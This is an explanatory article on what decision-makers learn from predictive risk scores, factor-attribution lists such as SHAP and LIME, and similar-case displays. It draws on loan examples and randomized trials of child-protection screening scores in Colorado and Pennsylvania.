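# What Users Learn from a Model's Score, Its Top Factors and Similar Cases

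## What a score, a factor list and a set of similar cases each show

Predictive models use records of what happened to others to estimate how likely something is to happen to a particular person or property. Lenders use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and child-protection agencies use them to rank reports of possible harm. The loan officer or social worker who receives the estimate usually had no part in building the model but often makes the final decision, so it matters what they see on the screen.

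The simplest option is a bare score, which gives the prediction as a probability, a rank or a label, without a reason. Many designers add a partial explanation, which shows only some of what is relevant to the prediction. One common form is a short list of the factors that moved the score most. A factor (technical papers mostly call it a "feature") is one piece of information the model takes as input, such as age or the number of past referrals. Another common form is a handful of similar cases, which are the past cases closest to the present one by some measure of distance.

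An invented loan applicant is 40 and has an income of $50,000. A lender's model puts her chance of default at 55%, meaning that she stops repaying within two years. The loan officer might see only that number, or might see three factors under it: her late payments, her heavy credit card use and her ten years in the same job. The screen might instead show five earlier borrowers who resembled her, two of whom defaulted.

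The score shows the officer the model's estimate of how likely the applicant is to default. The factor list also describes the model, by showing which pieces of information moved that estimate away from the usual one. The similar cases describe other people and what happened to them. None of the three displays settles whether the officer should lend.

### The score

A probability of 55% only makes sense over many cases. If the model is right, about 55 of every 100 applicants with that score will default. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and a lender can check it against old records. Suppose the model scored 200 past applicants at around 55%. If 110 of them defaulted, the score is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 did, the true rate was 35%, and officers who trusted the score overestimated the risk by 20 points. The lender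 has to repeat the check at other score levels, because a model can be accurate near 10% and badly off near 55%.

A model can be well calibrated and still be no help in telling one applicant from another. If 10% of a population defaults, for example, a model that gives every applicant a 10% chance of default is perfectly calibrated. Two applicants who share a well-calibrated score of 55% may also differ greatly in ways on which the model has no data. Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration either. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) point out in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* that some deep neural networks classify more accurately than simpler models but are poorly calibrated relative to them.

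Some agencies show a rank band instead of a probability. They sort cases by predicted probability and divide the list into equal groups, as with the 1-to-20 score in child-protection screening. With twenty bands, a 20 means only that a case is among the highest-scoring 5%. How worrying that is depends on how common the outcome is. If 2% of all cases end badly and the rate in the top band is ten times that, 80 in 100 cases in the top band still don't end badly. The difference in probability between neighboring bands can also vary widely, which the band numbers don't show. Moving from 10 to 11 may add a fraction of a percentage point, while moving from 19 to 20 may add fifteen points. A label is even less precise than a band, since a cut-off at 50% makes both 51% and 97% "high risk".

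### The factor list

A factor's contribution is the amount it moved this prediction up or down from a baseline, which is a reference case or an average. The contributions change if the baseline changes, so lenders who are legally required to give reasons for a refusal have to choose a single baseline.

The arithmetic is easiest for a linear model, which multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Models that predict a yes-or-no outcome commonly add in log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and a 10% chance has log-odds of about −2.2. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds to a probability, which is always between 0 and 1.

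For a linear model whose inputs are independent of one another, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the contribution of factor i as

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

or in words, the weight times the difference between this applicant's value and the average value. With invented weights, the loan applicant comes out like this:

| Factor | Weight, in log-odds | Average applicant | This applicant | Contribution |
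|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +0.3 for each | 1 | 4 | +0.9 |
| Share of card limit in use | +0.02 per percentage point | 45% | 80% | +0.7 |
| Years in present job | −0.1 per year | 6 | 10 | −0.4 |
| Twenty smaller factors, together | | | | +1.2 |

The baseline is the model's average prediction, −2.2 in log-odds, or 10%. Adding the contributions to it gives −2.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.4 + 1.2 = +0.2, or 55%. (Lundberg and Lee's formula gives the model's constant term as the baseline. That produces the right sum only if the weighted averages of the factors add up to zero; in general, the baseline has to be the average prediction.) An applicant with exactly one late payment would get a contribution of zero for it, however heavily the model weights late payments, because the average applicant has one.

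Suppose the screen lists only the top three factors. They raise the log-odds from −2.2 to −1.0, a probability of 27%, so an officer who rebuilt the score from the list would get about half the number on the screen. Each line is accurate, but the list omits twenty smaller factors, which average +0.06 each and together move the estimate as much as the top three. Adding a line that reads "all other factors: +1.2" would show their combined effect.

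A smaller problem is that the +0.9 for late payments is a fixed amount of log-odds, not a fixed number of percentage points. Added to the baseline first, it raises the estimate from 10% to 21%, a gain of 11 points. Added after all the other factors, it raises the estimate from 33% to 55%, a gain of 22 points. So there is no single answer to how many points the late payments added to the applicant's estimate.

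Many models are not linear, and then order matters in the log-odds as well. Suppose some other model adds 0.2 for late payments alone, 0.4 for heavy card use alone, and 1.6 for the two together. Counting late payments first gives them 0.2 and leaves 1.4 for card use. Counting card use first gives it 0.4 and leaves 1.2 for late payments. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members, is the average over all orders: 0.7 for late payments and 0.9 for card use, which again add up to 1.6. With M factors the general formula is

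φᵢ = sum over all sets S that leave out i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the prediction when only the factors in S are known, |S| is the number of factors in S, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly those factors come before i.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is Lundberg and Lee's application of this idea to predictive models. They justify it by proving that only Shapley values meet three conditions among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per factor. The contributions must add up to the prediction, an absent factor must get nothing, and a factor's contribution must never fall when the model changes to rely on it more. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation because our applicant's 23 factors form more than eight million possible sets. In practice, software estimates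 the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

The formula also leaves open how to fill in the unknown factors. It calls for the prediction "when only the factors in S are known", and most models cannot run with missing values. One method takes the missing values from other applicants, without regard to what is already known. Another uses values typical of people who share the known factors. Suppose the loan model uses late payments and ignores reminder letters, but each late payment triggers exactly one letter. Under the first method, the late payments keep their +0.9 and the letters get zero. Under the second, each factor gets +0.45, because knowing the letters is as good as knowing the late payments. The model and the applicant are the same in both calculations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, notes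 that the two versions agree only when the factors are independent, which the entries on a loan application rarely are.

LIME, proposed by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, produces the same kind of list for any classifier by fitting a simple model around one prediction. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear model to the results, with a penalty for complexity to limit the number of factors, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weighting and penalty were chosen by rule of thumb, so the contributions need not add up to the prediction. They derive the weighting that would make the same regression calculate Shapley values. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains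 that the linear model can be fitted to either probabilities or log-odds, which changes the units of the coefficients. A coefficient of 0.1 means ten percentage points on the probability scale, but about two and a half on the log-odds scale when the chance is near even.

The evidence suggests that these choices matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the factors in the same order. They conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions and that anyone who publishes a list of contributions should publish the assumptions with it, though a top-three list on a loan officer's screen seldom has room for them.

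### The similar cases

To find similar cases a designer needs a measure of distance. The simplest is the straight-line or Euclidean distance: take the difference on each factor, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. For two people described by age and income,

distance = √[ (age₁ − age₂)² + (income₁ − income₂)² ]

The loan applicant is 40 and earns $50,000. One borrower was 41 and earned $52,000, and another was 65 and earned $50,100. Most people would call the 41-year-old the better match. The formula puts the 65-year-old much closer, at a distance of about 103 rather than about 2,000, only because income differences in dollars are usually larger numbers than age differences in years. If the designer divides age differences by 10 years and income differences by $20,000, roughly the amounts by which people might ordinarily differ, the distance is 0.14 to the 41-year-old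 and 2.5 to the 65-year-old, so the 41-year-old is much closer.

Both scalings are design choices, not facts about the applicant. Someone decided that ten years of age should count for as much as $20,000 of income, and another designer could defend five years or twenty. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, count this freedom to define "near" among the reasons nearest-neighbour methods have stayed popular. They add that a poor choice of factors or distance can make prediction impossible. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, also note that where past cases are sparse, the nearest one may not be near at all. A screen that shows five neighbours without their distances looks the same whether those neighbours are near or far.

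Suppose the distance is sensible and two of the five neighbours defaulted. That is a rate of 40%, but five cases are too few to show that the model's 55% is too high. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 12% to 77%. If the risk in this group really were 55%, five people drawn from it would include two defaults or fewer about 41% of the time. Even if none of the five had defaulted, the true risk could plausibly be as high as 43%. These figures understate the uncertainty, because they assume that the five are a random draw from people with the same risk as the applicant, when they only resemble her on the factors included in the formula.

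More neighbours would narrow the range. With 200 defaults among 500 neighbours, it would be 36% to 44%. But the 500th nearest borrower is much less like the applicant than the fifth, and nobody can read 500 case files before making a decision.

The neighbours often show very little about the model. If the software searches the original inputs, the result describes the data, and the model that produced the 55% plays no part in the search. The search may put people of similar age at the top even if the model gives age no weight. Poché and colleagues describe several ways to bring the model in. One weights each factor in the distance by its importance to the model. Another, for neural networks, measures distance between the internal representations that the network computes just before its output. A third looks for past cases whose factor contributions resemble those of the present case. Poché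 and colleagues doubt that any of these reliably reflects the model's inner workings, and they find no agreement on which is best. They also point out that a person who sees two red, round objects may think the colour made them similar when the model responded to the shape. Similarly, the loan officer sees five borrowers but isn't told why they were grouped together.

Nearest-neighbour models avoid the problem because they predict by finding the closest past cases and taking a vote, so those cases fully account for the answer. Card and colleagues build a neural network that works in a similar way. It calculates the probability of default by adding up the weights of the past cases that defaulted and dividing by the sum of all the weights, with closer cases weighted more heavily. If three past cases have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first and last defaulted, the prediction is 1.0/1.5,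 or 67%, which an officer could check by hand. Card and colleagues concede that it remains hard to explain why the network places two cases close together. They also note that looking up neighbours gives only an approximate account of an ordinary network's prediction.

Even when a model bases its prediction on similar cases, showing only a few of them can mislead. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, distinguish the number of cases a model consults from the number a screen shows. Suppose the model consults fifteen borrowers and predicts default because eight of them defaulted. If the screen shows only the nearest five, of whom two defaulted, the visible cases suggest repayment, simply because the screen doesn't show the other ten. Showing all fifteen could overwhelm the reader, while having the model consult only five could make its predictions worse. Su and colleagues also replaced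 the final stage of several language models with nearest-neighbour and other simple classifiers, and found accuracy largely comparable to the originals. The cases then faithfully explain the replacement's predictions but not those of the original network, which may differ.

### What an explanation can add to a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask how much an explanation could improve a decision at best. They start from an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related across the population and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of a piece of information is the amount by which it raises that expected payoff.

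In their set-up an explanation is the output of a fixed function of the inputs and the prediction. Anyone who already has both, and knows the function, could work out the explanation without being shown it. Its arrival therefore rules out nothing that was still possible a moment before. Writing R for the best expected payoff,

R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

and the explanation is worth exactly zero. If the reasoner has every input that the model has, the prediction is worth zero as well, by the same argument. In the loan case the reasoner has read the application, late payments included. A line that reads "late payments: +0.9" is news about the model and no news about whether this applicant will repay.

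Taken literally, the result covers similar cases too. Guo and colleagues count a nearest-neighbour example as one more explanation, and five past cases add no information for a reasoner who already knows the whole pattern of outcomes. The loan officer doesn't know that pattern. Suppose she is unsure whether people like this applicant default at a rate of 20% or 60%, and finds both equally likely. Two defaults among five neighbours are slightly more probable if the rate is 60% (a probability of 0.23) than if it is 20% (0.20), so her confidence in the higher rate should rise from 50% to 53%. Four defaults among five would raise it to 98%. Past cases can provide evidence about the world that a factor list cannot, although the usual handful may not provide much.

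This depends on the screen showing what actually happened to each borrower. If it shows what the model predicted for them, the officer is looking at more output from the same model. If the model learned from those five borrowers, it has already used their outcomes in arriving at 55%, so an officer who trusts the score and then adjusts it for the neighbours counts those outcomes twice. The neighbours are most useful to someone who has reason to doubt the score.

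Guo and colleagues measured this in an example where a reasoner decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease has a payoff of 1, a needless one 0, and no biopsy 0.5, so the ideal reasoner orders one whenever the probability of disease is above one half. Having the patient's full data, instead of only the overall rate of disease, raised the expected payoff by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter. When the reasoner had only an explanation instead of the data, nearest-neighbour examples were worth more than LIME or SHAP output, but all three fell well short of the full data.

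Explanations can still help people under the theorem, but only because people fall short of the ideal. For example, an officer may skim an application with 23 entries and miss the late payments, and a list that puts them at the top corrects the oversight. I think the best argument for factor lists is that they draw attention to information people might otherwise miss.

 

In a study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants had to tell deceptive hotel reviews from honest ones. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points over judging without an explanation. Showing two nearest-neighbour reviews raised it by 8 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so the gain from the LIME highlights may have little to do with what they revealed about the model.

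### Causes, missing information and the right action

A contribution of +0.7 for card use means that the model's estimate is higher at 80% of the limit than at the average 45%, not that her card use makes her more likely to default. If a relative lent her the money to clear her cards, the model's estimate would fall, but she would owe as much as before. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods measure association, and that reading them as causal requires further assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even more rarely. Similar cases don't show causes either, because the five borrowers repaid or defaulted on the loans they actually got, and their files don't show what would have happened with smaller ones. The lender's records also have no outcomes for the applicants it turned away.

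All three displays omit information the model never received. If the applicant lost her job on Monday and the form has no place to record this, the 55% score does not reflect the loss, the factor list does not include it, and the search for similar cases did not use it.

The right action depends on what is at stake. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs $5,000. Lending is then profitable on average only if the chance of default is below one in six, so at 55% the lender refuses. A charity offering free debt advice could take the same 55% as a reason to call her first.

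Readers tend to fill such gaps themselves. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where users infer incorrect information that an explanation never conveyed. It proposes pairing explanations so that one makes up for the misreadings another can cause.

### Early studies of recommendations

Much of the early work on these displays concerned films, books and music. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl (2000) compared 21 ways of explaining why a system had recommended a film, and asked people how likely they would be to see it. A simple bar chart of similar users' ratings of the film did best. But the question measured persuasion, so an explanation could do well if it persuaded people to see a film they would not enjoy.

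In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney asked participants to rate a recommended book from the explanation alone, then again after looking at the book's details. They considered an explanation good if the two ratings agreed. A chart of similar users' ratings was the most persuasive display, but it led people to overrate the books. The two ratings agreed more closely when the explanation showed keywords from the book's description or a list of the participant's own earlier ratings that had influenced the recommendation.

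Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, asked whether people understood the system after an explanation, rather than whether they liked the explanation. They split an explanation's fidelity, or how accurately it describes what the model computed, into soundness and completeness. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is how truthfully each element describes the underlying system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation describes. The three-line list for the loan applicant is sound but incomplete. An explanation that replaces the real model with a simpler one, as LIME does, loses some soundness.

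The study's 17 participants listened to up to eight songs from a working music recommender. From about 200,000 listeners, the recommender found the 15 most like the participant, took artists from them, and chose songs with a set of 100 decision trees. Paper sheets explained each choice, and the researchers varied how sound and how complete the sheets were across four groups of four or five people. They scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct and incorrect statements about the system.

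Three of the four best scores came from the group with the most sound and most complete sheets, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium one to strike the best balance. People whose sheets were highly sound but left much out had some of the worst scores, which is a reason for caution about short, accurate lists. Sheets that covered everything but reduced the song choice to a single feature received the three lowest trust ratings; one participant could not see why the explanation kept coming back to loudness. The groups were so small that these comparisons are suggestive at most. Regardless of group, every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though their sheets listed all of its inputs.

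## Child-protection screening with a risk score alone

Child-protection agencies in the United States take about four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect. For each report, called a referral, staff have a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). They work from what the caller said and the family's past contact with the agency. A wrong screen-out can leave a child with someone who is hurting them. A needless investigation is intrusive, often stigmatising, and takes time that another family may need.

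Since 2016 several counties have added a bare score from 1 to 20 to this decision.

### What the Colorado teams saw

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of one such score in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals from November 2020 to March 2022.

In this county, about six social workers, at least one of them a supervisor, meet on weekday mornings to review the latest referrals. They read the account of the call aloud, look up the family's records, type notes into a shared document and talk until they agree. They screen in about 30% of referrals, compared with roughly half nationally.

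Software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it came up during the trial, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported the family again. The team's screen showed a score for each child in one group and no scores for the other. The teams knew about the trial, and managers encouraged them to look at the score but did not require it.

The score ranked children by their chance of being removed from home and placed in foster care within two years. The chance was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20, so about half the children who scored 20 stayed at home. As is often the case with rank bands, the steps were uneven. On average, the chance rose by about one percentage point per step from 1 to 15 and by almost seven per step from 15 to 20.

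A chart in the corner of the screen showed these percentages. The workers knew that the relationship was uneven, but in their meetings they seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 number. The most prominent number on the screen was the highest score of any child in the household. In the example that Grimon and Mills reproduce, three children score 16, 15 and 17, and the large number at the top is 17.

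The score comes from a LASSO, a regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights of less useful factors and sets many to zero. Its developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand, trained it on about 500,000 Colorado records from 2010 to 2014. It draws on several hundred candidate factors and leaves out race, ethnicity and disability. Most of its predictive power comes from the child's and other household members' past involvement with child protection. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, it ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

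The model does not use the present allegation, because the text of incoming calls never reaches the state servers that compute the score. If a caller reports that a father broke his son's arm, the score is the same as it would be for a complaint about a messy kitchen. The trainers warned the teams about this with two examples. State law requires the agency to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the score, even if the child has no history. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

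The workers knew what went into the score and what it predicted, but nobody told them why a particular child had scored 4 or 19. They could also look up nearly everything the model used. With that access, Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner would gain nothing from the score, but a team that has to piece together years of records and finishes most of its discussions in under 15 minutes might gain a good deal.

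The score predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, so it reflects their usual practices as well as the danger to the child. Grimon and Mills checked the score against hospital records that the developers did not have. Among children whose teams saw no score, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment.

### What happened to the children

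The teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Some teams may have looked at the score and forgotten to write it down, so actual use was probably higher.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after a child's first referral in the trial. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment:

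| Kind of visit | Per 1,000 children, no score shown | Change with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 79 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six outcomes fell, but none of the drops individually meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Injury admissions were 21% lower, at about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. The paper gives that 21% figure in its main table and conclusion but 29% in its abstract and introduction, which is another reason to treat both figures with caution.

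Grimon and Mills put the six measures on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the team could see the score (p = 0.046). If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur in a little under one trial in twenty. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 0.1 standard deviations to almost no reduction. For comparison, children who were removed during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the other children's.

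Grimon and Mills registered the hospital outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them into an index. They disclose this and report several alternatives, most of which agree. The weakest result is for a simple count of separate visits, which fell by 13% (p = 0.100). The most striking result is that the share of children in the top 1% of the index, the worst off, fell from about 15 per 1,000 to about 6 (p = 0.004), though they had not registered that analysis either. A programming error also disrupted the random assignment for part of the trial, so they had to drop 238 children and adjust for the size of some sibling groups.

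There was no clear change in removals or further referrals, though the trial was too small to detect even a 15% change in removals. An accidental check supports the main result. For 11% of the children in the score group, the tool was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look up the score. Those children did about as well as the children in the group without scores.

On balance the score probably reduced harm, but nobody should be confident about how much.

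### Why a bare score might have helped

The teams screened in high-scoring children at about the same rate with or without the score, and the total number of investigations stayed the same. In both groups, the screen-in rate barely changed as scores rose from 1 to 20. The result therefore can't be explained by the teams sending more investigators to high-scoring children.

This is less odd than it sounds, because the allegation often determines the decision legally, and the score does not take the allegation into account. Many high-scoring families also already had an open case or had recently been investigated. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year.

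Having the score seems to have changed which children the teams picked to investigate among those with the same score. Grimon and Mills infer this from the children whom the teams screened out. Random assignment means that the two groups faced the same dangers to begin with, and screened-out children are not investigated. If the screened-out children in the score group later come to less harm, their teams must have been better at telling who was safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower than for screened-out children in the other group, significant only at the 10% level. Among screened-out children with a score of 20, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had no score and about 0.1 above when it had one (p = 0.070).

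The investigation results support the same conclusion. Investigators found an injury on about 6% of the children they visited in the group without scores and about 11% in the group with scores. The investigators did not have the tool, so a high score is unlikely to have made them look harder.

The meeting notes may help explain this. Teams with the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody (up 4.1 percentage points from 59%, p = 0.059). They were also more likely to use time-related words, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (up 4.3 points from 65%, p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some of the work of adding up a family's history, which left them more attention for the new call and for everyone in the home.

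That fits where the benefits appeared. Harm fell by about 0.10 standard deviations for the children whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", about half of the total, and did not fall for the rest. Referrals that took the team 15 minutes or more showed a similar pattern.

The evidence from the notes is still fairly weak. Grimon and Mills grouped the words according to how they thought the tool might shift attention, so they found changes they were already looking for. When they trained a model to guess from the topics in the notes whether a team had seen a score, it ranked a pair of referrals correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also can't rule out that any number on the screen, high or low, would have reminded people to think about the family's history. Testing this would require an agency to show its staff made-up scores about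 real children.

The score may also have reduced a racial disparity. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score investigated Black children far more often than other children, and the gap largely disappeared among teams that had the score. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

Grimon and Mills also estimated whether the model could have done as well without the workers, since state law ruled out a trial. They ranked the children whose teams had no score and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30%. If the team's decision matched the model's, they used the child's actual outcome. If the team had investigated a child outside the top 30%, they assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the model. If the team had not investigated a child in the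 top 30%, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

Teams with the score did slightly better than the model alone under realistic assumptions, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Relying on the model alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. The trial is therefore moderate evidence that workers did better with the score than without it, but only weak evidence of complementary performance, in which person and model together do better than either alone.

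### The explanations that were never tested

The original plan was more ambitious. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, lists four arms:

1. no tool
2. score and explanation
3. score only
4. explanation only

The explanation would have shown how much certain risk factors had raised or lowered the score, and let the team change a factor's value and see how the score changed. The score with the explanation was meant to be the main treatment, and the score alone was a side comparison.

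In September 2022, six months after the trial ended, a note in the registry recorded that only two arms had gone ahead, one with the score and one without. The partner organisation had requested this for feasibility reasons. Teams in the score group saw the score without any explanation.

As a result, the best field evidence on these tools does not show whether giving reasons with the score would have helped. Reasons might have shown a team that a score of 17 came mostly from an older half-brother's record, but they might also have taken up the time the score seems to have saved, or made a poor score more persuasive.

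A four-arm trial might not have settled the question either. Splitting the same children into four groups instead of two would have raised the standard error on the harm index from 0.025 to about 0.035. If the explanation had added as much benefit as the score itself, the trial would have had roughly a 30% chance of detecting the added benefit. Grimon and Mills wrote in the registry that the extra arms would probably be too small to give more than suggestive evidence.

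### Two other counties

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another randomized trial, which followed 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors received a risk score along with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

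Both trials suggest that children benefited, but for different reasons. The Northampton supervisors did more for high-scoring children, as one would expect with a risk score. The Colorado teams did not, but seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Further referrals fell in Northampton but did not clearly change in Colorado, where the evidence of benefit comes from hospitals. A fall in referrals is harder to interpret than the hospital evidence, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the people callers were worried about.

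The third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), relies on an unplanned software limitation instead of random assignment. A large county in the western United States introduced a score in December 2021, but its system could display the score in morning meetings and not in afternoon ones. Which referrals came up in the morning depended partly on chance, so the afternoon meetings can serve as a rough comparison group.

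Haim and Vaithianathan studied about 130,000 records of children on referrals between 2020 and 2023. They concluded that the score made teams somewhat less likely to screen in low-risk referrals and led them to move some cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment. They found no such effect for high-risk referrals, and the effects faded over time even though more teams were consulting the score.

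These results need more caution than those of either trial. The comparison depends on knowing how mornings and afternoons differed before the score was introduced, and the county's timestamps were too unreliable to show that. Once the score was in use, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, at about the same average risk, but the records cannot show how much of that gap already existed. In one passage, the paper attributes the overall effect to screening in more low-risk referrals, which is the opposite of its conclusion. Vaithianathan also helped develop the kind of tool that the paper evaluates.

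This county's screen added a colour and a category to the number, from green for "very low" to red for "very high". Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just below a category boundary with referrals just above it, whose predicted risks were almost the same. Teams screened in more of the referrals just inside red than of those just below, in orange, and sent more of them to a formal investigation. There was no similar jump at the other boundaries, and at the lowest one the rate unexpectedly fell. If the result at the top boundary holds up, the display itself affected how teams handled these referrals.

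### Making sense of a number without a reason

Records of what people say when they see a score are rare. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 videotaped meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The meetings covered 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams with access to a score. The score came from an earlier tool related to the one in the Colorado trial. Both tools used a 1-to-20 scale and predicted removal within two years.

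These workers, too, talked only about the 1-to-20 score and never about the percentage shown with it. They had to make a yes-or-no decision from the score, and couldn't when it fell in the middle of the scale. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." The percentage would have been more informative. In Douglas County, any score below 9 meant a chance of removal under 5%, and a 20 meant a 35% chance. In the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, a 20 meant a 48% chance, so even an experienced worker could not use what she had learned about the scores in one county to interpret them in the other.

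When the score matched what the workers had already decided, they noted it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a matching score. When the score did not match, the workers looked for a fault in the tool. They said that it gave too much weight to old reports, or that it could not account for a parent having stopped drinking two weeks earlier. One team attributed a surprising score to "the alcohol".

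Some of these explanations were sound, because the tool did rely on history and had no information about the new allegation. Others were guesses that nobody in the room could check. For instance, workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool had no data on such records. They made a game of predicting the score from the family's history before looking it up. Most of them knew little about how the tool worked, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

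The transcripts contain only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider ambiguous evidence of physical abuse. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uneasy about screening out an allegation of sexual abuse just because the child already had another open referral. Across the referrals, the score had no significant association with the decision (p = 0.72).

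That last figure does not show that the score was useless, because the Colorado trial also found almost no relation between scores and investigations, and the children there still seem to have been better off. The timing of the score may matter more. In Colorado, the team looked up the score after hearing the account of the call, and then deliberated. In Douglas County, the team was supposed to reach an initial view before looking at the score, which could then do little more than confirm or contradict that view. No one has compared the two orders directly, and the Douglas recordings date from the tool's first months, with workers who knew that researchers were watching.

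### Guesses and wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used these scores the longest. It introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 for the staff who answer its child-abuse hotline, and the Colorado tools follow the same pattern.

The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would be removed from home. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that later versions dropped the first prediction because a high score could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a family with a hostile neighbour who phones every month is likely to be reported again, whatever happens in the home. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening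 Decisions* (Vaithianathan and Jiang, 2019) dates the change to December 2018, when the county also changed the data sources and the display. Because the scores now meant something different, screeners who had learned from experience what a case scoring 17 looked like had to learn it again.

Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed screeners and supervisors and watched them at work. The screeners had received little training in how the tool calculated a score, so they developed their own theories. Like the Douglas County teams, they guessed the score before looking and learned from their wrong guesses. Many came to believe that a large family or a long record with the agency raised the score, and they discounted high scores that they attributed to these factors.

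Their theories were reasonable, since people who see hundreds of cases with a score beside each can pick up real patterns. But a screener who sees only the total cannot tell whether family size mattered in the case in front of her. She may discount a 19 for the number of children in the home when something else raised the score. Kawakami and colleagues also found a mismatch of purpose, because the screeners mainly asked whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted removal over two years. Some screeners wanted the tool to show the reasons for its scores, which would have helped with the guessing but not with this mismatch.

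A fault in the tool made it possible to test whether people can tell when a bare score is wrong. For a time after the launch, the system miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores that the model should have produced.

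They first established that the tool had changed what screeners did, since people who ignore a score cannot be misled by it. They then found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, whereas full automation would have followed it every time. Screeners showed this pattern even for very high scores, where the county's rules called for an investigation by default and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

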